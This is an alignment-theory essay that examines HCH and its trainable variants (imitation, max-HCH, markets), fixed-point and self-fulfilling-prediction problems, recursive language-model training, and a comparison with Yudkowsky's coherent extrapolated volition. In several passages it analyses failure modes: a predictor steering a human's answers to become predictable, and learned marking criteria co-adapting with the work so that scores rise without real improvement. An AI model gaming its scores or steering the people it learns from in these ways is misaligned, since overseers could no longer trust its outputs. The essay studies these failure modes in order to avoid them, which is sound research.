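- HCHᴾ uses a prediction algorithm P. Its answer is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- max-HCHᴬ uses a reinforcement learner A, which learns by trial and error to produce outputs that score highly. Its answer is whatever A outputs when it tries to get the best rating from a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.
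- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ uses a market of traders. Its answer is the market's prediction of what a human will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ.

All three definitions are circular, like HCH's own, but they lead to different equations. HCHᴾ must satisfy T = P(F(T)), where P(F(T)) is the table that P produces as its prediction of F(T). This is the same as HCH's equation only if P makes no mistakes. The market's equation also matches HCH's only if the market makes no mistakes.

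max-HCHᴬ differs from HCH even if A is perfect, because H rates answers instead of writing them. Suppose H is asked for a factor of 15 and always writes 3 without consulting anyone. HCH's answer is then 3. But she would give full marks to 5 as well, so A may output either. Well-founded queries therefore don't guarantee a unique answer here. H might also give full marks to a proof that she could never have found, or to a false one with a mistake that she can't spot.

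### P's prediction of HCH

Christiano warns that HCHᴾ is "totally different" from P's prediction of HCH. The conjecture with three lemmas shows why. Suppose P is good at guessing which conjectures are true but can't write proofs. If someone asks P what HCH would say, it can guess that such an enormous tree would eventually find a proof, and predict "true".

HCHᴾ's answer is P's prediction of what Hugh would say after asking HCHᴾ about lemmas A, B and C. P can't write the proofs, so Hugh receives three replies with no proofs. He would then write "I could not make progress", and P predicts this. Both predictions may be correct, but they are about different things. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general, and points out that none of the three versions can be more capable than the system it uses.

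In Christiano's Arbital version, the warning is about max-HCHᴬ instead. He thinks a learner that maximises the score HCH would give is much more likely to lead to good actions than max-HCHᴬ is. But ordinary training can't use HCH's scores, because nobody can give them to A. A real person who consults the current system can supply a score or an answer, which is why the trainable versions refer to themselves and not to HCH.

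### One predictor after another

Training in stages avoids the circularity. In his comment on Christiano's post, Harth starts with a predictor that has learned to imitate H alone, and then trains a new predictor at each stage. Read literally, his formula has each one predict the output of the one before, which would leave nothing new to learn after the first stage. Harth's guide gives the version he presumably means, where each new model imitates Hannah consulting the previous one. If T₀ is the first predictor's table, the stages are

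Tₙ₊₁ = P(F(Tₙ)).

Harth defines HCHᴾ as the limit of these stages, and notes that nobody can reach it because that would take infinitely many rounds of training. A bigger problem is that the limit may not exist. With a perfect P, the stages are the same as the depth-limited trees discussed earlier, which can cycle forever.

With an imperfect P, each stage also inherits the mistakes of the one before. Suppose that each round of training shifts the probabilities in any row by at most one percentage point, and that H averages fewer than 0.9 consultations per question. Inherited errors then shrink by at least a tenth at each stage, so in the long run the total error is at most

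1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 percentage points.

The models therefore converge to near HCH's only solution, though they may keep fluctuating around it. But if H takes the majority answer from three replies, errors can grow, because voting amplifies any slight bias that a round of training introduces.

Harth assumes that Hannah gains more from consulting the model than the next model loses by imitating her imperfectly. Each model would then be more competent than the last, but the models wouldn't necessarily converge, since competent answers can keep changing. If they did converge, the limit might not be HCH. Harth's example is chess, which an HCH tree could play perfectly by searching every line. A trained model has to answer much faster than the tree, so it can only match the tree where a faster method exists. Harth therefore describes HCH as what this training is meant to approximate, insofar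 as the imitation works.

### A moving target

In practice, one model can keep learning instead of being replaced at each stage. Hubinger calls this imitative amplification in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested a method of this kind on five toy tasks. In one, the model had to find where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same reshuffle. A hand-written algorithm, instead of a human, split each question into easier ones.

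The model started with random answers. It first learned to copy the answers that the algorithm could give without help. With the model's help, the algorithm could then answer slightly harder questions, the model learned to copy those answers too, and so on. Christiano and colleagues describe the model as chasing a "moving target". It learned all five tasks and was at most modestly slower than a model trained directly on the correct answers.

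This is encouraging for HCH with well-founded queries. The model learned to answer questions in the same order that the earlier proof covers them, starting with those that need no consultation. But the experiment doesn't test what happens when H's questions form a loop.

Christiano and colleagues also warn that the training questions must include every sub-question that comes up. If H asks a kind of question the model never trained on, the reply is whatever the model happens to produce, and the answers that depend on it may be wrong too.

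### Self-fulfilling predictions

Suppose H has to choose between a café at the harbour and one at the station, and she always follows P's prediction. If P predicts "harbour", H reads "harbour" and writes "harbour", so the training data match the prediction. The same would happen with "station", so training has no error to correct in either case.

A wrong answer can persist in the same way. In the earlier example, H sees the right answer by herself only one time in ten and otherwise takes a majority vote. She ended up either mostly wrong or almost always right, depending on the leaf answers. In training, the model's starting answers play the role of the leaf answers, so they alone can determine which solution the model reaches.

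Some training methods would also favour answers that make H predictable. If P says "harbour" half the time, H does too, and even the best predictor can't know which café she will write. If P always says "harbour", its predictions are never wrong. Ordinary imitation treats H's answers as fixed, so steering her doesn't improve P's score. But if the training method also rewards P for how its replies affect later data, P can score better by always naming the same café. Training then selects a solution because it makes H predictable, which is the wrong reason to prefer it.

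The market has a similar problem. Traders who bet on "harbour" raise its price, H reads the market's prediction and writes "harbour", and the traders collect their winnings.

Christiano was partly replying to this worry when he said that someone would have to work to rule out a bad solution, since cousin_it had asked whether an approximation of HCH would find the right fixed point. Having H ask only smaller questions would rule out bad solutions, because training would then have only one solution to find. Other people have suggested changing the training itself.

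### Mixing earlier stages

One suggestion is to train each stage on a random mix of several earlier ones, which can stop a cycle. In the earlier example, where H always writes the opposite of the reply she gets, the stages can alternate between 60% and 40% "yes" forever. If she instead consults one of the last two models at random, the next few models answer "yes" 50%, 55%, 47.5% and 48.75% of the time, approaching 50%.

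The alternation continues if the mix contains only the latest model and the one two stages before it, because the two answer "yes" equally often.

Mixing helps the process settle but doesn't select a solution. If every model in the mix outputs "harbour", the next one will too. Mixing also lets the search for a factor of 7 settle, but only on its useless random answer.

### Keeping real human answers in the data

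Another suggestion is to keep a high proportion of real human answers in the training data. This can select a solution if those humans consulted nobody, because their answers then don't depend on P's. If they consulted P, they may have just repeated its replies, in which case adding more of their answers only makes P more confident in those replies.

Suppose H, left to herself, chooses the harbour 60% of the time, and that a fraction r of the data comes from her unaided answers. The probability p of "harbour" must then satisfy

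p = 0.6r + (1 − r)p.

If r is above zero, the only solution is p = 0.6.

This works so easily because H consults the machine only once. If she consults it up to k times, a small change in its answers can change hers by up to k times as much. To guarantee a unique solution for every such H, r must be greater than 1 − 1/k, or more than 90% if she consults it up to ten times.

The unique solution also solves a different equation from HCH's. If unaided Hugh has no idea about the conjecture and 90% of the data are unaided answers, the model will output "no idea" at least 90% of the time, even if the tree could have proved the conjecture.

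### Asking when hypotheses disagree

A third suggestion is for the predictor to ask a real person whenever plausible hypotheses give different predictions of what she would say. In theory, the predictor learns from each answer and needs to ask less often over time. This would address errors in imitation by making P(F(T)) a reliable copy of F(T), but it wouldn't select among the solutions of T = F(T).

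In the café example, one hypothesis might be that H prefers the harbour, and another that she repeats whatever she reads. If the machine has always said "harbour", both hypotheses predict "harbour", so the predictor never asks H. If it did ask, and she consulted the machine as usual, she would say "harbour" again. Asking her could change the outcome only if she answered without the machine, and that answer isn't necessarily HCH's.

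Random checks would catch cases where all the hypotheses agree but are wrong about H. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a scheme in which the system, whenever it needs feedback, consults a human with a small probability, for example 0.001%. But random checks don't remove a self-fulfilling answer if the human consults the system before she gives her feedback.

### Language models that consult copies of themselves

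Researchers have recently trained language models to pass parts of a task to copies of themselves. These systems look a lot like HCH, but they are trained for a different goal.

The training target can be another model's behaviour. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) trained a small model on 1,000 selected runs of a much larger one. In those runs, the larger model divided each task and sent the parts to the small model, so the small model was trained to divide and delegate tasks as the larger one did.

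More often, the target is a high score. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) runs the same model at every node of the tree and rewards each node for completing its own task. An exact check or another language model determines whether the node succeeded, or else the node is scored on the result of the whole task. *General learned delegation by clones* (2026) uses a single score for the whole team. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) also starts from the team's result, but adjusts each helper's credit when a judge can tell whether its report helped.

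In these systems, T = F(T) holds for good and bad models alike, at least until the tree reaches its depth limit, because every copy is the same model and answers as the model itself would in its place. Training changes the model that plays H until the scores improve, whereas HCH keeps H fixed and looks for a table that matches her.

In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) also train a model with fake replies in place of its copies' answers. The model therefore learns to respond to an invented table of replies, and what it learns carries over to real use only if its copies' replies are similar enough to the fake ones.

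A fixed target avoids self-fulfilling answers, but a model may still learn the wrong rule. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) train models on examples of a known rule for solving problems recursively. They point out that two predictors can fit the same examples and disagree elsewhere. For example, a model that sees the whole computation may learn to copy an intermediate result that happened to equal the final answer in training. Keeping each sub-problem separate, as HCH does, removes that particular shortcut.

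The closest parallel to max-HCHᴬ is the method in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026). A model writes the marking criteria for each sub-task before handing it to a copy, and another copy does the marking. Lyu, Li and colleagues warn that if the overall task reward also trained the criteria, the marking and the work could adapt to each other, and scores would then rise without the work improving. They therefore train the criteria to rank attempts that passed an outside check above attempts that failed it.

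This outside check is the kind of extra work Christiano called for, but it needs someone or something that can tell good attempts from bad ones. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks with no external objective, where the only standard is how the human combines the answers to sub-questions. If HCH is supposed to define H's enlightened judgment, there is no separate record of that judgment to check the answers against.

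## Is HCH better defined than coherent extrapolated volition?

There is no record of H's enlightened judgment to check answers against, so we can rely only on what the definition itself specifies. Christiano claimed only that HCH is more precise than the alternatives he knew. The best known of these is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the goal for a very powerful AI system.

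### From Fred's diamond to humanity's wishes

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense of the word, is for box B. This volition is easy to work out because it only requires correcting one of Fred's beliefs.

If Fred comes from islands where nobody has heard of AI, it is much harder to say how he would want someone to write an AI system's code. He would need years of education, new skills and answers to moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky notes that different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs.

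In what Yudkowsky calls "poetic terms", CEV is what humanity as a whole would wish for if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we want to be, and had grown up together for longer. It includes only what these extrapolated wishes agree on, and our wishes also determine how the extrapolation is done.

An AI would find Fred's volition by taking his brain state and everything else it knows and doing "something complicated". Yudkowsky calls this step the dynamic. He warns that the name doesn't guarantee anything about the process, because he could give the same name to one that imagines a potted plant in Fred's place and interprets the waving of its leaves.

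### What the poetic terms leave open

The population is the least vague part of the definition. Yudkowsky would start with the billions of people alive today and let their combined volition determine whether to include chimpanzees later. But a six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only the infant's own wishes might produce a kind of super-infant. He trusts the majority's volition to resolve this, but that doesn't settle what the infant contributes at the start.

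The changes to each person are less clear. "Knew more" is straightforward when someone is choosing between two boxes, but Yudkowsky says he is "arbitrarily" stretching "thought faster" to include thinking smarter. To illustrate changes of character, he imagines that Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, although Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing. If the AI reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, the modeled Fred rejects the murder, so the murder isn't part of Fred's volition. Most readers will agree, but somebody has to decide to change Fred's hatred to fit his principle rather than the reverse. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why a desire about one's desires should override the desire it is about, since both are just desires.

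The AI must also model how people influence one another, because someone who grew up alone in a padded cell would want different things. The AI may leave out influences that people wouldn't want to count, such as Yudkowsky's example of trash-talk television. Which influences to leave out is a further choice.

The order of these steps can change the result. Yudkowsky specifies one part of the order: the AI establishes which desires Fred wants included before it works out his volition. But if Fred would exclude his curiosity about other religions now and include it after a year of reading, the result depends on whether he learns more before or after he decides what to include. There is also a loop, because the AI is meant to look ahead for things that people will regret, but its own output shapes that future. Yudkowsky was still working on how to stop this from becoming an infinite recursion.

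The extrapolation has no fixed endpoint either. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as she is now, ranging from volitions she would accept immediately to ones she would find incomprehensible. He thinks distance should weaken the case for doing something faster than the case for not doing something. For example, if our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a fairly good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. He doesn't give a unit for distance, and he would let medium-distance volitions determine how much to trust the remote ones.

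Coherence means that many people strongly agree and their agreement isn't canceled by strong disagreement from others. Yudkowsky says a weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%, but he gives no formula for weighing preferences. He moved these rules out of the initial dynamic before finishing the essay, because they could make it too hard for people to change the rules later.

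He didn't present any of this as a finished definition. He says the programmers' first version must be "well-defined in an engineering sense", and that he might abandon CEV within a year. So we are comparing HCH's short definition with a long description of something that nobody has defined yet.

### CEV has a fixed-point problem too

Since people's wishes also govern the method, CEV is partly circular. Write E for a method of extrapolating people's wishes, and W(E) for the method they would choose if E worked out their wishes. A method that people would keep satisfies

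E = W(E),

which has the same form as HCH's T = F(T) and can have several solutions for similar reasons. Suppose three flatmates decide everything by majority vote, and two of them prefer it that way. A vote on the voting rule keeps it. If they had started with a rule that every decision must be unanimous, the third flatmate could block any change, so that rule would survive too.

Yudkowsky recognised that different starting methods might lead to different self-consistent methods. If several were each best by their own standard, his response was "okay. Whatever", as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. Multiple solutions are a more serious problem for HCH if its purpose is to specify one person's judgment.

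Unlike HCH, CEV has a starting point, because programmers must write an initial method before anyone can use it to choose a better one. CEV therefore resembles the depth-limited trees, in which the leaf answers can determine which solution the tree reaches. But Yudkowsky doesn't supply the initial method, so nobody can carry out the first step.

CEV does have an advantage over HCH in handling contradictions, because it explicitly allows for "no answer", whereas Christiano's machine is supposed to answer everything. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wouldn't want a banana if she got one, and would complain about not having one if she didn't. She contradicts herself in the same way as the H who always says the opposite, which leaves HCH's equation with no deterministic solution. Yudkowsky calls this "muddle" and gives muddled wishes less weight. If muddle and unpredictability become too great,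 the AI leaves the question pending, calls a programmer or shuts down rather than guessing.

*What I Think, If Not Why* gives a later version of Yudkowsky's idea, in which the AI considers all the possible reflective equilibria of the human species, the states in which people's principles fit their judgments about particular cases. It then adopts whatever has the most coherent support across them. A person can now have more than one endpoint, but the definition then needs a way to weigh them. If Fred becomes a pacifist in most futures where he reads a certain book and a soldier in most of the others, his contribution depends on how much weight the futures with the book receive.

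### Does HCH have a structure that CEV lacks?

Adam Shimi places HCH midway between a pure abstraction and a plan for a real system. He thinks CEV clarifies what researchers should aim for but not how to build an AI that achieves it. HCH has a structure, a tree of people who consult one another, which researchers can try to approximate as closely as possible.

A team can build an HCH tree with two levels, study it and add a third, but nobody can start on extrapolated volition's "had grown up farther together" in the same way. However, adding levels only brings the tree closer to a definite target if its answers settle, and if the people in it have certain habits, the answers never do.

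Shimi also describes CEV as if it concerned one person who has all the facts, enough time to consider every option, and enough self-knowledge to catch her own biases. Yudkowsky's CEV must also combine the volitions of billions of people. HCH avoids that problem as long as it copies only one person.

HCH's larger advantage is that it uses H as she is, so nobody has to work out what she would be like if she started with more knowledge, a faster brain or a kinder character. She does what she would really do in that room, and only the machine is idealised.

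This makes HCH useful for completing vaguer definitions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility U(w) of a possible world w as how good the writer would judge w to be "after an idealized process of reflection". That phrase is as vague as CEV, even though the notation is mathematical. If U(w) were instead defined as HCH's answer to "How good is w, from 0 to 100?", it would have a definite value whenever HCH has exactly one answer. Asking HCH "What would humanity want if it knew more?" helps much less, because H has to decide what the question means.

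The table compares the two ideals on each gap.

| Gap | CEV | HCH | What HCH does with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting person or people | Everyone alive, with infants and some others unresolved | One person in one state and setting, whom someone must choose | Moves it into a parameter |
| Combining people | Coherence, without a formula | Nothing to combine if H is one person | Closes it for a single person |
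| Idealising process | Changes to knowledge, thinking, character and upbringing, mostly without an order | H works as she is and consults the machine, with her room, instructions and message format unstated | Closes part of it and moves the rest into parameters |
| Stopping point | Distance, without a unit or a limit | H's time is unstated, and the equation needs no depth | Moves time into a parameter and removes depth from the equation |
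| Existence | Wishes may be too chaotic to extrapolate | Contradictory habits can leave no solution | Shares it, unless answers may be random and messages and calls have limits |
| Uniqueness | Several self-consistent methods may exist | Several solutions may exist | Shares it, unless H's queries are well founded |

### One person and an enormous computer

Christiano (2012) tried a different way of making such a goal precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, four years before he named HCH. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a way to find out what is valuable instead of a list of values. Christiano believed he had given the first precise specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

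The proposal has three main parts:

1. Researchers record how a person responds to various inputs. The definition takes the simplest mathematical model that fits these records and treats it as the person.
2. The model "lives" in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power. She can think for centuries, make copies of herself or simulate a whole community to help her.
3. The process eventually outputs a number that says how good things are, and the AI tries to make this number as high as possible.

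The AI only needs to reason about what the output would be, without running any of this. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to letting n be the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but very hard to calculate.

Christiano later said that the aim was to write code that would produce the value if run for a very long time. This approach avoids the equation T = F(T). A program with no input and no random choices has at most one output, so the value is unique if it exists. It may not exist, because the person might never finish. One commenter worried that an environment with unlimited computing power would give her a tremendous incentive to put the task off forever. A deadline with a default output would guarantee a result, as depth limits do for HCH.

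The first part of the 2012 proposal also defines the person as a mathematical function, whereas Christiano's definition of HCH relies on someone pointing at a man, Hugh. The word "simplest" still requires a fixed language for writing models, because a model that is short in one language may be long in another, and a rule for ties. With both, the function is definite even if it models the person poorly. HCH's definition could use the same function.

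The proposal still involves many choices. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whether the model should get hungry. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, but knowing what hunger is like is part of how people come to care about suffering. After centuries of reflection, a choice like this could change the final answer. On this view, the proposal replaces the question "What is right and wrong?" with "How long do we run the simulation?", which people have hardly any intuitions about.

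The objection shows that the proposal defines a family of goals, as HCH defines a family of policies, but not that any one of those goals is vague. A model that runs for 500 years has one output or none, whether or not it includes hunger. According to the post, the person's moral views might also stabilise if the simulation runs long enough, though this could depend on the other choices.

### Does idealising a person give one result?

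In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm recommend that people working on machine values consider ideal preference theories, in which what is valuable depends on what people would want under ideal conditions. Philosophers have argued about these theories for decades, and one long-standing objection is that the ideal conditions don't lead to a single result.

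In the 1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati made objections of this kind to the view that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she had full information, including what each possible life would be like. To compare life as a nun with life as a gambler, she has to know what living each is like. If she lives one after the other, memories of the first affect her experience of the second. Sobel considered erasing her memory between lives and returning all the memories at the end, but it is unclear how one person would respond to all of them at once. Rosati stressed that a person's traits affect how she takes in information. There may be no set of traits that would let her appreciate every life and still be recognisably herself.

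Most of this doesn't apply to HCH, because nobody in the tree needs full information. One copy of H can study the nun's life and another the gambler's, and neither is affected by the other's work because both start from the same state. H's reaction to their written reports may depend on which she reads first, but her own habits determine which she requests first, so if she is deterministic, the order is part of F. HCH has a definite answer here, though the answer might have been different if H had happened to think of the gambler before the nun.

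Carlsmith takes the objection further by imagining an idealised version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This self wants to fill the world with intricate flowing machines, for reasons the real Carlsmith can't understand, and says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Either it has seen something important or its values have gone wrong. But on the theory Carlsmith is examining, the idealised self's attitudes are what make things valuable, so no separate truth could settle the matter. The answer depends on which idealising procedure is the right one, and he considers three ways to choose it.

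- One could choose a procedure without regard to what the person thinks of it, such as giving her full information. But the result may depend on the order in which she learns things, and facts alone don't tell her how to resolve conflicts between her values.
- One could use the procedure she actually favours. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about everything else.
- One could use the procedure she would favour after idealisation. This is circular, and too many procedures pass the test. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

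HCH avoids the difficulty about being torn because it depends on what H does, not on what she favours. Suppose she can't decide whether moral intuitions or general principles should take priority when they conflict, and she goes with whichever she thought about last. Her HCH may then have exactly one answer even though her values don't support it over the alternative, in which case HCH is more precise than the judgment it is meant to specify.

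The brainwashing problem corresponds to HCH's universal answer, which well-founded queries exclude unless some copy comes up with it herself.

Carlsmith also finds that he can always ask why any limit on the procedure isn't higher. If ten copies of him thinking for a thousand years define his values, why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of copies to check the first? Treating HCH as an equation gives a good answer about layers. If T is a solution, letting H consult T gives T again, so another layer changes nothing. This is the main benefit of HCH's self-reference, and the 2012 proposal has no equivalent. But the equation doesn't justify giving H an hour instead of a week.

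A defender of idealisation can hope that reasonable procedures converge. Carlsmith thinks some agreement is likely even if they don't. For example, he doesn't expect any of his plausible idealised selves to want to eat as many bricks as possible. But in a discussion of Yudkowsky's views, a commenter called Marcello argued that there is no particular reason to expect extrapolation to be coherent, because small early differences can grow. Nobody has tested how much agreement would remain on hard questions, for CEV or for HCH.

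### Is a stated parameter better than a vague phrase?

Suppose two researchers disagree about whether villagers would keep their small school open if they thought the matter through. If the researchers are using CEV, they may be unable to tell whether they disagree about the villagers or about what "knew more" means. With HCH, they can say that they both copied the mayor, but one gave each copy an hour and the other gave each copy a week. They can then change the time and keep everything else the same.

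The best argument for HCH's precision is that parameters such as its time limit can be varied. Even small trees of real people, despite their differences from HCH, might show whether an answer depends on the time limit. If the mayor's answer is the same with an hour, a day and a week, the researchers have some reason to stop worrying about the time limit for this question. The phrases that define coherent extrapolated volition can't be tested this way until someone turns them into parameters.

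But suppose the answer is "close it" after an hour, "keep it" after a day and "close it" again after a week. The researchers must choose a time limit, and the idea of enlightened judgment gives them no reason to prefer any of the three. Whichever they choose will give a definite answer, but the choice will be arbitrary, like defining "tall" as at least 183.7 centimetres.

Anyone could make CEV precise in the same way. They could take everyone over 16 on a particular day, use the 2012 method to make a model of each person, let the models live together for a simulated century with a good library, and adopt whatever 70% of them want at the end. If they also fixed the rules for the simulation and for what happens when agreement falls short of 70%, the procedure would have a definite result. Few people would accept that these are the right numbers for determining what humanity would want, and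 the choice of an hour for HCH is no better justified.

HCH still requires fewer and simpler choices than CEV. CEV needs something similar for most of HCH's parameters, as well as rules for improving people and combining their wishes. We also know what kind of answer would fill each of HCH's blanks, such as a name, a number of hours or a maximum file size, but not what kind would specify CEV's "more the people we wished we were".

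HCH is therefore easier to make precise, but this doesn't make "enlightened judgment" equally definite. If the mayor's answer changes when the time limit goes from an hour to a day, the two limits define two precise ideals with different answers. Deciding which one is her enlightened judgment requires a standard from outside HCH.
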